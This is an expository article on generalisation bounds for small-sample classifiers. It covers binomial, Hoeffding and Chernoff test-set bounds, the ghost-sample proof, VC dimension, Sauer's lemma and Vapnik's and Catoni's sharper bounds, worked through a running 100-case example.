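# Generalisation bounds in place of held-out testing for small-sample classifiers

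## Why scarce data make a classifier's error hard to measure

A classifier is a rule that assigns each new case to a class, such as patient or healthy control, or good or poor prognosis. A training method builds the rule from cases whose class is already known. One way to judge how often the rule will go wrong on new cases is a generalisation bound, which adds a penalty to an error rate observed on the available data. The sum is an upper limit on the future error rate, except with some small, stated probability. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis published the theory's central result in 1971, and theorists have mostly used the theory to explain why learning works at all. Bounds also appeal to people with only a few dozen or a few hundred cases, because the standard way to measure a classifier's error is to test it on cases kept out of training, and such a small dataset has few cases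 to spare.

Samples of that size are common in some fields. *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size* describes research with autistic adults in which a single data point can take up to 4 hours of an experimenter's time and 6 hours of a participant's. Varoquaux (2017), in *Cross-validation failure*, pooled the sample sizes of 642 brain-imaging studies and found a median of 89. The review *From Single-Modal to Multi-Modal Artificial Intelligence in Alzheimer’s Disease* reports that nearly a quarter of studies on AI for Alzheimer's disease have fewer than 100 participants.

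### True error, training error and the usual estimates

The true error, R, of a classifier is the probability that it mislabels a new case from the population that produced the data. Nobody has the whole population, so R cannot be observed. The training error (also called the resubstitution error) is the share of the training cases that the classifier mislabels. It is easy to compute but usually lower than R, because the classifier was fitted to those same cases. The generalisation gap is R minus the training error.

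With many features and few cases, a classifier's training error can be far below its true error. For gene-expression data, where thousands of measurements describe each of a few dozen patients, *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection* notes that the training error is usually zero. In-sample estimates can also be too optimistic outside classification. In *Counteracting the overestimation of effect size in mass-univariate brain-wide association studies*, Goltermann, Winter and colleagues (2026) examined a point in the brain where body mass index explained essentially none of the variation in grey matter across 3,401 people. In samples of 25 people, the in-sample estimate of the explained share went as high as 0.43.

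As a running example, suppose a laboratory has n = 100 labelled cases and d = 2 features per case, and its training method searches for the straight line that best separates the two classes. The chosen line mislabels 20 of the 100 cases, so the training error is 0.20. The laboratory wants an upper limit on R and accepts a probability δ = 0.05 that the limit fails.

Hold-out testing is the simplest remedy for the optimism of the training error. The laboratory sets m cases aside, trains on the other n − m, and counts errors on the m. K-fold cross-validation reuses the data by dividing the cases into K equal groups, training K classifiers that each leave out a different group, testing each on the group it left out, and averaging the errors. Leave-one-out is the case K = n. The bootstrap draws n cases with replacement, trains on the draw, tests on the cases that the draw missed, and repeats this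 many times. Since a draw contains only about 63.2% of the distinct cases, the bootstrap error tends to be too high, and the popular .632 version averages it with the training error, using weights of 0.632 for the bootstrap error and 0.368 for the training error.

The average value of a K-fold cross-validation estimate equals the average true error of classifiers trained on n − n/K cases, so it is a nearly unbiased estimate of the training method's average error. But the laboratory will use one particular classifier, trained on all n cases, and *Estimating misclassification error* warns against treating a cross-validated figure as the error of that classifier.

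### What a held-out test can certify

Hold-out testing has a clean mathematical theory, and it sets the standard for everything else. Fix a classifier first, then draw m fresh cases independently from the population. Each case is a biased coin toss that comes up "error" with probability R. The number of errors therefore follows the binomial distribution, and the chance of k or fewer errors is

P(at most k errors) = Σ C(m, j) Rʲ (1 − R)ᵐ⁻ʲ, summed over j = 0, 1, …, k,

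where C(m, j) counts the ways to choose j cases out of m. The binomial tail test-set bound turns this around. Having seen k errors, take the largest value p for R at which k or fewer errors would still have probability at least δ. That p is the upper limit. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, gives the short proof. The limit lands below the real R only if the observed count sits in the lower tail of the real distribution, a tail of probability less than δ. So the limit holds with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the population and whatever the classifier. Independence of the cases is the only assumption.

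For zero errors the sum has one term, and the limit is the value of p for which (1 − p)ᵐ = δ. With m = 20 and δ = 0.05, this gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 0.139, so a classifier that makes no errors on 20 held-out cases could still have a true error of almost 14%. To certify a true error below 5% with the same δ, the laboratory would need 59 held-out cases without an error, more than half of its data.

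For other counts a computer has to solve the equation, and before computers were cheap people preferred looser formulas. The Chernoff bound comes from a trick with exponentials. If X is the number of errors, then X ≤ k exactly when e^(−λX) ≥ e^(−λk), for any λ > 0. Markov's inequality (a non-negative quantity exceeds a value v with probability at most its mean divided by v) then gives

P(X ≤ k) ≤ e^(λk) (1 − p + p e^(−λ))ᵐ.

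Choosing the best λ turns the right-hand side into exp(−m · kl(q, p)), where q = k/m is the observed error and

kl(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

measures how far apart two error rates are. Setting the expression equal to δ gives the Chernoff limit: the largest p with kl(q, p) ≤ ln(1/δ)/m. The Hoeffding form follows from one more loosening, kl(q, p) ≥ 2(p − q)², and needs only a pocket calculator:

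R ≤ q + √(ln(1/δ) / 2m).

The differences between the formulas are not small at these sample sizes. All the limits below use δ = 0.05.

| Held-out cases | Errors | Exact binomial | Chernoff | Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0.139 | 0.139 | 0.274 |
| 20 | 4 | 0.401 | 0.462 | 0.474 |
| 40 | 8 | 0.332 | 0.379 | 0.394 |
| 100 | 20 | 0.277 | 0.309 | 0.322 |

With zero errors, the Chernoff limit equals the exact one, while Hoeffding's is twice as large because its penalty does not shrink when errors are rare, even though the error count then varies less. If the laboratory trains on 60 cases and tests on 40, 8 errors is a plausible outcome, and the exact limit of 0.332 is 0.06 lower than Hoeffding's. With 6 errors in 20 held-out cases, the exact limit rises to 0.51, which is vacuous for two equally common classes because a coin toss has an error rate of 0.5.

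An upper limit on the error should have high coverage and be tight, but these aims conflict. Coverage is how often, over repeated samples, the limit lies at or above the true error, and it should be at least 1 − δ. A limit is tighter the closer it is to the true error. A limit of 1 always covers the true error but is too loose to be useful. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (André, Heitz and colleagues, 2026) tested confidence intervals on 456 combinations of model and medical-imaging task. It treats coverage as the first criterion and width as the second, and notes that coverage describes a procedure over many samples, not a single interval.

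The common textbook interval, the observed error plus or minus two standard errors, too often misses the true error when the classifier is good. Langford objects that zero errors on the test set produce an interval of zero width. A classifier with a true error of 0.10 makes no errors on 20 test cases with probability 0.9²⁰, about 12%, and the textbook upper limit is then 0, below the true error. The exact upper limit with 20 cases is always at least 0.139, so it never falls below this classifier's true error.

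Confidence intervals show how uncertain a published accuracy can be. The brain-imaging study *Beyond Anatomy* (2026) gives the example of 95% accuracy on 60 test subjects, or 57 correct answers. The two-sided 95% confidence interval for that accuracy runs from about 86% to 98%. This interval is for one fixed model and does not account for model selection.

### The dilemma

Every case held out for testing is lost to training, and with only 30 to 60 cases this can make the classifier much worse. *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2021) studies alternatives in that range for this reason. Keeping more cases for training leaves a test set too small to guarantee much about the error. *Which Is Better* (Brun, Xu and Dougherty, 2007) shows that minimising the worst-case variance of the hold-out estimate would mean training on one case from each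 class and testing on all the others, which gives "an excellent error estimate for a useless classifier".

The effect of losing training cases depends on the problem. Flint, Cearns and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic misestimation of machine learning performance in neuroimaging studies of depression*, varied training and test size separately, using brain scans from 1,868 people, half of them with major depression. With a fixed test set of 300, average accuracy stopped improving once the training set reached about 30 people. The signal was weak (61% accuracy on the full data), and a crude linear rule was enough to capture it.

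A classifier's measured accuracy can vary widely when the test set is small. Researchers trained one classifier on 1,254 people and tested it repeatedly on random groups of 20. Its measured accuracy ranged from 35% to 95%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If each of 20 independent cases has a 61% chance of being classified correctly, the expected standard deviation is 10.9 points, so chance alone can account for the variation without poor training. With 100 test cases, the range narrowed to 51–79%.

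### How the estimates behave in small samples

Cross-validation uses every case for both training and testing, which seems to avoid the dilemma, but the evidence on how well it works at small n is mixed. Much of the unfavourable evidence comes from genomics.

*Classification and Error Estimation for Discrete Data* (Braga-Neto, 2009) reviews an experiment with a simple classifier, which uses the features to sort each case into one of b bins and assigns each bin the majority class of its training cases. Because the rule is so simple, exact formulas exist for the training error and for leave-one-out, with no simulation noise. The experiment used samples of n = 20, ten cases per class, from artificial populations tuned so that the average true error was about 0.20. The figures for four-fold cross-validation (repeated ten times) and the .632 bootstrap came from 20,000 simulated samples per population.

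The training error was the most optimistic estimate, increasingly so as the number of bins grew, but it varied least from sample to sample. Leave-one-out and four-fold cross-validation were nearly unbiased but varied most. The bootstrap clearly beat cross-validation in root-mean-square distance from the true error, which combines bias and spread. With very few bins, around four, the training error was more accurate than cross-validation and matched the bootstrap. Braga-Neto limits that last finding to samples under 30, simple classifiers and low to moderate error rates. Within those limits, the training error, which textbooks dismiss, can be more accurate than cross-validation because the rule has little freedom to overfit, an intuition that generalisation bounds make precise.

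A worse result concerns correlation. One would hope that a sample with a low estimated error tends to be a sample whose classifier has a low true error. In a companion calculation the correlation between the two was generally below 0.3, and for leave-one-out at n = 20 with 32 bins it was negative. The consequences follow from the variance of the deviation between an estimate and the true error,

Var(estimate − R) = σₑ² + σ² − 2ρσₑσ,

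where σₑ and σ are the standard deviations of the estimate and of the true error over repeated samples, and ρ is their correlation. Put in σₑ = 0.10, σ = 0.05 and ρ = 0.3, values chosen only for illustration. The deviation then has a standard deviation of 0.097, so the estimate follows the differences between one sample's classifier and another's hardly at all.

The pattern also appears in real data. Dougherty and Dalton (2013), in *Scientific knowledge is possible with small-sample classification*, reproduce an experiment on gene-expression data from 295 breast-cancer patients. Each round drew 50 patients, selected 10 genes, fitted a linear classifier, computed its leave-one-out error, and then closely approximated its true error using the remaining 245 patients. Over 10,000 rounds, the leave-one-out error had almost no relation to the true error. Dougherty and Dalton conclude that estimates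 like this are "worthless". That is strong, and whether it holds depends partly on what the estimates are used for. Leave-one-out was still roughly right on average, but it could not show whether a particular sample had produced a good or a bad classifier.

The root-mean-square error of a hold-out estimate is guaranteed to be at most 1/√(4m) for any population, where m is the number of test cases. With 20 test cases, that is 0.11. The corresponding bound for leave-one-out with the binning classifier is 0.506 for a sample of 200, which is too large to be useful.

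Varoquaux reports similar numbers for brain imaging. He generated artificial two-class data on which a linear classifier reaches 75% accuracy, cross-validated it, and compared the result with its accuracy on 10,000 new cases. Combining these simulations with earlier experiments on real scans, he suggests margins of ±15 percentage points for 30 cases, ±10 for 100, ±6 for 300 and ±3 for 1,000. The true accuracy falls above the range about 5% of the time and below it about 5% of the time. For 100 independent tests, the binomial margin would be ±7, so cross-validation was somewhat less precise. The spread of results across folds does not reveal this, because the folds share training data and are not independent.

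Flint and colleagues found the same problem in classifying depression. Leave-one-out cross-validation on random groups of 20 people gave accuracies from 10% to 95%, and on groups of 100 the range was 35% to 81%.

None of this makes a single hold-out split the better choice. On medical images, *On Cross-Validation for Hyperparameter Optimization of Deep Learning Image Classifiers* (2026) found a lower estimation error for cross-validation than for hold-out validation in all 24 comparisons, with the largest advantage at the smallest sample sizes. In *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026) found that, on real data, averaging over 20 random splits reduced evaluation noise as much as a test set up to about 11 times larger would have. Repeated splitting requires only more computing time and gives a more precise estimate of how well the method performs, but it doesn't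 guarantee any limit on the error of the one classifier that the laboratory ends up with.

### Estimates and bounds

Cross-validation and the bootstrap estimate the true error, and their estimates can be too high or too low. The binomial tail gives a bound, which is an upper limit on the true error with a stated probability of failure. Researchers have also built better estimates from the training error alone. These are easy to mistake for bounds because they, too, correct the training error upwards.

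Bolstered resubstitution estimates a classifier's error from its training data. The plain training error gives each training case a weight of 1/n and adds up the weights of those on the wrong side of the decision line. Bolstering spreads each weight over a small cloud around the point, commonly a normal distribution, and counts the share of the cloud on the wrong side. For a straight line and a round normal cloud with standard deviation s, a correctly classified case at distance t from the line contributes Φ(−t/s) of an error, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Such a case contributes 0.16 of an error if it is one standard deviation from the line, and a case exactly on the line contributes 0.5. Correctly classified cases near the line therefore add to the estimate, which rises towards the true error without any retraining.

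Ghane and Braga-Neto (2021), in *Generalized Resubstitution for Classification Error Estimation*, place this method in a wider family, generalised resubstitution, whose members all replace the point weights with a smoother distribution. The estimate stays optimistic if the clouds are too narrow and becomes pessimistic if they are too wide. Ghane and Braga-Neto prove that, under conditions on the class of rules and on the smoothing, the estimate converges to the true error as n grows. The theorem contains no δ and no bound that holds at n = 100, so a laboratory with 100 cases cannot use it to calculate how far the estimate may be from the true error.

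Brun and colleagues argued that the choice between hold-out and full-sample training should depend on the expected 95% upper limit on the true error of the resulting classifier, rather than on which method gives the better classifier or the better error estimate. They compared hold-out testing with leave-one-out, five-fold cross-validation, the .632 bootstrap and two forms of bolstering, across several classifiers and artificial populations. Hold-out had the highest, and so the worst, expected limit every time. To find these limits, they simulated thousands of samples from a known population and observed how the true error varies for a given estimate. A laboratory with one data set and an unknown population cannot calculate the limits this way.

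A train-set bound would fill the gap. It is an upper limit on the error, computed from the same cases used to choose the classifier, and it holds for any population. The binomial formula alone cannot provide one. If the laboratory in the running example had fixed its line before seeing the data, 20 errors in 100 cases would give R ≤ 0.277. But the laboratory chose the line because it made few errors on those 100 cases, and the coin-tossing argument applies only to a classifier fixed before the data are seen.

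Picking the best of many rules on the same small test set can severely distort the estimate of its error. Suppose 50 rules guess at random, independently of one another, and each is scored on the same 20 cases. For any single rule, the exact 95% upper limit on error falls below the true error of 0.5 only when the rule makes five errors or fewer, which happens 2% of the time. For the best of the 50, it happens about 65% of the time, so coverage drops from 98% to 35%. Varoquaux tested this on a brain-scanning data set by scrambling the labels so that nothing could predict them, then trying almost 50 standard analysis pipelines. With only 4 of the 12 scanning sessions, cross-validated accuracy reached 71%.

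The laboratory searched every straight line in the plane, not just 50 rules. A bound that allows for this search must hold for all those lines at once, including any line fixed in advance. For the running example, 0.277 is therefore in effect the lowest value a valid train-set bound can give, and any amount above that comes from allowing for the search.

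## How Vapnik's bound is built

Hoeffding's formula gives an upper limit of 0.32 on the true error rate for 20 errors in 100 cases, but the laboratory cannot use that limit because its training method used those same cases to choose the line. A line can make few errors because it classifies new cases well or because it happens to suit this sample, and a search for the lowest training error favours both kinds of line.

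*Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) gives an example in which Hoeffding's formula fails when applied to training error. Each case is a number drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1, and its class is −1 below 0.5 and +1 from 0.5 upwards. The classifier returns the stored label for each training case and assigns +1 to every other number. Its training error is 0 for any n. Its true error is 0.5, because new cases almost never match stored ones and half of them belong to class −1. With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's formula would put the upper limit on the true error at 0.039. This limit is too low for every sample, not only for unlucky ones.

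### A finite list of rules

The repair is easiest to see when the training method chooses from N rules that the laboratory wrote down beforehand. Hoeffding's inequality applies to each rule on the list separately. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, a fact called the union bound. So if each rule's limit may fail with probability δ/N, the probability that any of the N limits fails is at most δ. Putting δ/N in place of δ gives, with probability at least 1 − δ and for all N rules at once,

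R ≤ training error + √(ln(N/δ) / 2n).

This bound is uniform, meaning it holds for every rule on the list at once. It therefore holds for whichever rule training picks, regardless of how training picks it.

The penalty depends on the number of rules only through its logarithm, so long lists are practical. With 100 cases and δ = 0.05, the penalty is 0.122 for one rule, 0.186 for 50 rules, 0.223 for 1,000 and 0.290 for a million. Dividing δ by the number of rules also corrects the limits for the 50 random guessers scored on 20 cases. With δ/50 = 0.001 in the exact binomial formula, a limit falls below 0.5 only if a rule makes two errors or fewer. The best of the 50 does this in about 1% of samples, so the limit now fails that often instead of in 65% of samples.

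An example from Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, takes the formula to the other extreme. A university has 2n students, and the task is to predict from a student's ID number whether their birthday falls on an even date. The list contains every possible assignment of "even" and "odd" to the IDs, 2²ⁿ rules in all. Training on n students can always find a rule that makes no errors on them, but its true error is at least 0.25 on average, because at least half the students were not in the training sample. The penalty for 2²ⁿ rules is more than 0.83 however large n is, so the bound is still true but useless.

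The union bound is loose when rules resemble each other. Two lines that disagree on one case in a thousand will nearly always have misleading training errors on the same samples, but the sum counts the two failures separately. The bound also gives every rule an equal share of δ. Seldin shows that unequal shares are just as valid if the laboratory fixes them before seeing the data. A rule that received half of δ would have a penalty of 0.136 at n = 100, and the others would have larger penalties.

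There are infinitely many straight lines, so N is infinite and so is the penalty. A crude fix is to count only the lines a computer can store. If each line is stored as three 32-bit numbers, there are at most 2⁹⁶ lines, and the penalty is 0.59. This bound is valid, but it depends on the number format, which has nothing to do with how flexible straight lines are.

### The ghost sample

A line can move a little without crossing any of the 100 cases, and this leaves its training error unchanged. A rule's labelling of a set of cases is the list of answers it gives on them. Infinitely many lines produce at most 2¹⁰⁰ labellings of 100 cases, so one could try applying the union bound to labellings instead of lines.

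The bound for a finite set of classifiers cannot be applied directly by counting labellings instead of classifiers. Two lines with the same labelling share a training error, but their true errors can differ, because new cases may fall between them. The possible labellings also depend on the sample, so they are not fixed in advance. Iosevich, Vagharshakyan and Wyman (2026) count labellings this way anyway in *A Refinement of Vapnik–Chervonenkis' Theorem*. In their version of the theorem, a gap larger than ε between training error and true error has probability at most 2 · m(n) · e^(−2nε²), where m(n) is the largest number of labellings of n cases.

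A small example contradicts this formula. Suppose each rule calls some finite list of points "patient" and everything else "healthy", and the population consists entirely of patients, no two alike. The rule that lists the 10 training cases has a training error of 0 and a true error of 1. Such rules can label 10 cases in all 1,024 possible ways, so for ε = 0.9 the formula gives a probability of at most 0.0002, although this gap between training and true error occurs with every sample.

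Vapnik and Chervonenkis solved the problem by eliminating the true error. Their proof instead uses a second sample of n cases, drawn independently from the same population. It is called a ghost sample because it is never collected and appears only in the proof. They drafted their results in July 1966, announced them in 1968, and published the proofs in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities* (1971).

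Suppose that, on the real sample, some line has a true error more than ε above its training error. Which line this is depends on the real sample but not on the ghost sample, so for the ghost cases it is a rule fixed in advance and the coin-tossing argument applies. Its average number of ghost errors is nR. A binomial count reaches or exceeds its average with probability above 1/4, provided R is larger than 1/n. Leboeuf, LeBlanc and Marchand (2021), in *Improving Generalization Bounds for VC Classes Using the Hypergeometric Tail Inversion*, build their proof on this fact. So whenever a bad line exists, its error on the ghost sample is also more than ε above its training error at least a quarter of the time. It follows that

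P(some line has R − training error > ε) ≤ 4 · P(some line has ghost error − training error > ε).

The right-hand side involves only 2n cases. Two lines that label all 2n cases alike have the same training error and the same ghost error, so they count as one rule here. The drawbacks are the factor 4 and having to compare two noisy error rates instead of one noisy rate and a fixed number. The 1971 proof and Seldin's textbook compare the two samples at a difference of ε/2 instead of ε. This is simple to prove but gives a much larger penalty, which is above 1 for straight lines and 100 cases.

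### Random swaps

The real and ghost cases come from the same population, so it makes no difference which n of the 2n cases count as real. One can therefore draw all 2n cases first and then divide them at random. Vapnik and Chervonenkis average over every ordering of the 2n cases. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a variant in which each real case is paired with a ghost case and a coin toss decides whether the two swap.

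If the 200 cases of the running example are held fixed, together with one line that mislabels 60 of them, only the division into a real half and a ghost half is random. Each half gets 30 errors on average. The sample would be misleading if the real half had 20 errors or fewer and the ghost half 40 or more, a difference in error rate of at least 0.20. Counting the possible divisions gives this outcome a probability of 0.0016.

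A formula that holds for any total number of errors has to be looser. The probability that the ghost error exceeds the training error by ε or more is at most about e^(−nε²), which is 0.018 for the same difference. The formula is looser partly because it must allow for a line that mislabels 100 of the 200 cases. The number of errors in each half varies most for such a line.

The estimate holds for every possible set of 200 cases, so it also holds on average over the sets drawn from any given population.

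The union bound is now legitimate, because the possible labellings of the 200 cases are settled before the random division. If there are at most m(2n) of them, then

P(some line has R − training error > ε) ≤ 4 · m(2n) · e^(−nε²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε gives a penalty of √((ln m(2n) + ln(4/δ)) / n). The remaining step is to find m(2n).

### Growth function, VC dimension and Sauer's lemma

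The growth function m is the largest number of different labellings that a class can produce on a given number of points. For rules of the form "patient if the measurement is at most a", the growth function on r points is r + 1, since only the position of the threshold among the points matters. A class that can label points in every possible way has a growth function of 2ʳ. The penalty for such a class is above 1.17 at every sample size, so training on more cases never makes the bound informative.

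"Largest" refers to the placement of points that allows the class the most labellings, not to the placement in the data. Taking this maximum makes the count valid for any population but too high for most, because the growth function does not depend on how the cases are actually arranged. If the two features in the running example were perfectly correlated, all 200 cases would lie along one line, and straight-line rules could only cut that line at a point. The rules could then produce only 400 labellings, and the penalty would be about 0.32.

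The VC dimension, h, summarises the growth function in one number. A class shatters a set of points if it can label them in every possible way, and h is the size of the largest set it can shatter. For straight lines in the plane, h = 3. Lines can shatter three points at the corners of a triangle, because a suitable line exists for each of the eight labellings. They cannot shatter any set of four points. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the others, no line can separate it from those three. If the four form a convex quadrilateral, no line can separate one pair of opposite corners from the other.

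Three points in a row also cannot be shattered, because no line separates the middle one from the other two. This does not lower h, because only one set of three points needs to be shatterable.

For flat boundaries in d dimensions, Burges (1998) proves in *A Tutorial on Support Vector Machines for Pattern Recognition* that h = d + 1. These boundaries can shatter a set of points exactly when the arrows from one of the points to the others are linearly independent, meaning that no arrow is a combination of the rest. At most d arrows can be independent in d dimensions, so the largest set they can shatter has d + 1 points. If the boundaries have no offset, and so must pass through a fixed origin, h = d.

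For linear rules the VC dimension h equals the number of adjustable parameters, but this isn't true in general. Burges describes a class of functions with a single parameter α, which output +1 when sin(αx) is positive and −1 otherwise. A suitable α gives any desired labels to the points 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, however many there are, so h is infinite.

The link from h back to the growth function is Sauer's lemma, which Vapnik and Chervonenkis also proved in their 1971 paper. For a class with VC dimension h,

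m(r) ≤ C(r, 0) + C(r, 1) + … + C(r, h).

The proof sets one of the r points aside and looks at the labellings of the other r − 1. Let B(r, h) be the largest possible number of labellings of r points when the class can shatter no more than h of them. The remaining r − 1 points have at most B(r − 1, h) labellings. Some of these occur twice in the full set, once with each label on the missing point. The labellings that occur twice cannot shatter h of the remaining points, because adding the missing point would then make h + 1 shattered points. There are therefore at most B(r − 1, h − 1) of them, and

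B(r, h) ≤ B(r − 1, h) + B(r − 1, h − 1).

This is the rule that generates Pascal's triangle, and repeating it down to one point gives the sum of binomial coefficients.

The lemma implies that either a class can label points in every possible way, however many there are, or from some size onwards its growth function rises no faster than a power of r. In the running example, with h = 3 and 200 points, the sum is 1,333,501, while the number of conceivable labellings is about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰. The logarithm of the growth function is therefore about 14, compared with 139 for an unrestricted class.

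### Vapnik's formula and the running example

The sum of binomial coefficients is at most (er/h)ʰ when r is at least h. With r = 2n, the logarithm of this is h(ln(2n/h) + 1). Putting it into the penalty gives the form that Burges quotes from Vapnik's 1995 book. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in the class satisfies

R ≤ training error + √((h(ln(2n/h) + 1) − ln(δ/4)) / n).

Leboeuf and colleagues give the full version of the bound, which includes a 1/n term that most presentations drop. The term comes from the ghost-sample step and adds 0.01 to the bound when n = 100.

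For the laboratory's line, h = 3, n = 100 and δ = 0.05:

- ln(200/3) = 4.20, so h(ln(2n/h) + 1) = 3 × 5.20 = 15.60;
- −ln(0.05/4) = 4.38;
- the sum is 19.98, and √(19.98/100) = 0.447.

With a training error of 0.20, the upper limit is about 0.65, or 0.66 with the extra 1/n. Hoeffding's formula would have given a limit of 0.32 for a rule fixed in advance. If the two classes are equally common, a limit of 0.65 is vacuous. The laboratory would need about 250 cases, with the same training error, for the limit to fall below 0.5.

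Most of the penalty comes from the number of labellings, which accounts for 15.60 of the 19.98 under the square root. The permitted failure probability δ accounts for 3.00, and the factor 4 from the ghost sample for 1.39. Leboeuf and colleagues note that a better argument could at best reduce the 4 to 2, which would lower the penalty by less than 0.01. Using Sauer's sum directly, instead of the simpler upper bound (er/h)ʰ, would give a penalty of 0.430. For a fixed rule, Hoeffding's formula has only the 3.00 under the root. It also divides by 2n instead of n, because it doesn't compare the training error with the error on a second noisy sample.

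| Features d | VC dimension h | Penalty, n = 100 | Penalty, n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.395 | 0.142 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.447 | 0.164 |
| 5 | 6 | 0.561 | 0.213 |
| 10 | 11 | 0.688 | 0.269 |

With 100 cases and ten features, the limit is already vacuous for balanced classes, even if the line makes no training errors. With 34 or more features, the penalty alone is above 1. For two features, increasing the number of cases from 100 to 1,000 reduces the penalty only by a factor of 2.7.

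The penalty is 0.447 for every line in the class, whether the line separates the cases by a wide gap or a narrow one, and whether or not an expert would have guessed it before seeing any data. The bounds for two lines therefore differ only if their training errors differ. Burges points out that a class with a higher VC dimension may still do better in practice at the same training error, since the formula gives an upper limit on the error and not a prediction of it.

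### What "distribution-free" buys

Vapnik and Chervonenkis described their conditions as not depending on the distribution, and bounds of this kind are now called distribution-free. The laboratory does not have to assume that its measurements follow a normal distribution, that the two classes have equal spread, or that a straight line is the right shape of boundary. Some of the labels may be wrong, as long as the same mistakes are equally likely in future cases. The only inputs to Vapnik's formula are the training error, n, h and δ.

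The bound also holds for any training method. The laboratory can minimise the training error, fit a logistic regression, draw the line by eye, or try all three and keep the result it prefers. The bound covers whichever line the laboratory chooses, because it holds simultaneously for every straight line in the same two features.

The bound does not cover a choice made outside the class. Suppose the laboratory measured 1,000 features and used the same 100 cases to find the two that separate the patients best. There are 499,500 possible pairs, each with its own class of lines. The union bound over pairs adds ln(499,500) = 13.1 under the square root, which raises the penalty from 0.447 to 0.575. If the laboratory still quoted 0.447, it would have no guarantee. That figure would be correct if the laboratory had picked the two features from earlier research.

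The bound still holds only if the cases are independent and new cases come from the same population as the training cases. Two scans of the same person therefore do not count as two cases. Seldin illustrates a failure of the second assumption with a language model trained on The Wall Street Journal and then applied to Twitter. The laboratory might face the same problem if it used its classifier at a hospital whose patients are older or whose scanner is a different make.

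Because the bound covers every population, its penalty must be large enough for the worst of them. The 1971 paper also states that training errors approach true errors across a whole class if and only if the average logarithm of the number of labellings, divided by n, tends to zero. This average depends on the actual population and can be far below the worst case. A laboratory that knows nothing about its population beyond 100 cases cannot calculate the average, so Vapnik's formula uses the maximum.

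## Sharper versions of the VC bound

Vapnik's formula gives the laboratory a limit of about 0.65, but another formula also called "the VC bound" gives 1.46 for the same 100 cases. The name covers a family of bounds that share a growth function and a ghost-sample argument but have different constants. These constants make a large difference at this sample size, though they would hardly matter with a million cases.

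The theorem that Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved in 1971 is the loosest common form. It gives a probability of at most 4 · m(2n) · e^(−nε²/8) that some rule's training error and true error differ by more than ε. Setting this equal to δ gives the penalty

√((8/n) · ln(4m(2n)/δ)).

Vapnik's later form replaces 8/n with 1/n, so the original penalty is always √8, or 2.83, times as large. A factor of 4 comes from comparing the real and ghost samples at a difference of ε/2 instead of ε. The remaining factor of 2 comes from the random split into halves. The 1971 estimate allows for as much variation as if the n real cases were drawn from the 2n with replacement, but drawing them without replacement halves the variance.

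For straight lines in two features (h = 3) and δ = 0.05, the penalties are:

| Cases n | Original form | Vapnik's form |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.26 | 0.447 |
| 500 | 0.63 | 0.223 |
| 5,000 | 0.23 | 0.080 |

Both columns use the estimate (2en/h)ʰ for the growth function. Using Sauer's sum of binomial coefficients instead lowers the original penalties slightly, to 1.22, 0.61 and 0.22. With a training error of 0.20, the original limit needs about 2,650 cases to fall below 0.5, while Vapnik's form needs about 250. Later authors have removed much of the slack in the 1971 result. Course notes such as Georgia Tech's *A second look at the theory of generalization* present that result, so a reader who tries it on a small dataset may conclude too quickly that VC theory has nothing to offer there.

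### Relative deviation

An error count varies less when errors are rare, and neither formula above makes use of this. Vapnik's relative-deviation bound does. Write r for the training error and E for the quantity under the root in Vapnik's penalty,

E = (ln m(2n) + ln(4/δ)) / n,

which is 0.200 in the running example. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in the class satisfies R − r ≤ 2√(E · R). Solving for R gives the form that Leboeuf and colleagues use:

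R ≤ r + 2E(1 + √(1 + r/E)).

With no training errors this is 4E, which shrinks roughly like 1/n, whereas Vapnik's ordinary penalty √E shrinks like 1/√n. At 5,000 cases, 4E is 0.025 and √E is 0.080.

Because of the factor 2 in front of its root, the relative form is tighter than the ordinary one only where the limit is under 0.25, since 2√(E · R) is smaller than √E only when R is below 1/4. For straight lines with no training errors, reaching that point takes about 380 cases. With a training error of 0.20 it takes more than 13,000, and with 0.25 or more it never happens. In the running example the relative form gives 1.16, much worse than the ordinary one, and even with no errors on the 100 cases it would still give 0.80.

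### A larger ghost sample and a better variance term

The ghost sample is never collected, so it doesn't have to be the same size as the real one. *Improved Vapnik Cervonenkis Bounds* (Catoni, 2004) makes it k times as large. The difference between the error rates on n real cases and kn ghost cases has a variance proportional to 1 + 1/k. Equal samples therefore give twice the variance of a comparison with the fixed true error, while k = 19 adds only about 5%. The union bound must then cover the labellings of (k + 1)n cases, but this loosens the bound only slightly because the number of labellings enters through its logarithm.

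Catoni also changed the variance term. Each case is either an error or not, so its variance is R(1 − R). The relative-deviation bound uses R instead, which makes little difference at R = 0.02 but overstates the variance at R = 0.42, where the true value is 0.24.

To separate the two effects, Catoni worked through an example with 1,000 cases, h = 10, δ = 0.01 and a training error of 0.20:

| Bound | Ghost cases | Variance term | Upper limit |
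|---|---|---|---|
| Vapnik's relative form | 1,000 | R | 0.610 |
| Larger ghost sample | 9,000 | R | 0.516 |
| Better variance | 1,000 | R(1 − R) | 0.460 |
| Better variance, sharper proof | 1,000 | R(1 − R) | 0.445 |
| Both changes | 19,000 | R(1 − R) | 0.426 |
| Both changes, sharper proof | 17,000 to 19,000 | R(1 − R) | 0.421 |

The variance term accounts for more of the improvement here, and Catoni calls its effect decisive when the training error is not small. But measuring from 0.610 overstates the improvement, because that figure comes from Vapnik's relative form, which does badly at a training error of 0.20. Vapnik's ordinary form, which Catoni does not include in the comparison, gives 0.464 on the same numbers, so the gain over the better of Vapnik's two formulas is about 0.04.

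Catoni's sharpest version for a class of VC dimension h reads

R ≤ (r + D + √(2D · r(1 − r) + D²)) / (1 + 2D), where D = (1 + 1/k)² · (h ln(e(k + 1)n/h) + ln(1/δ)) / n.

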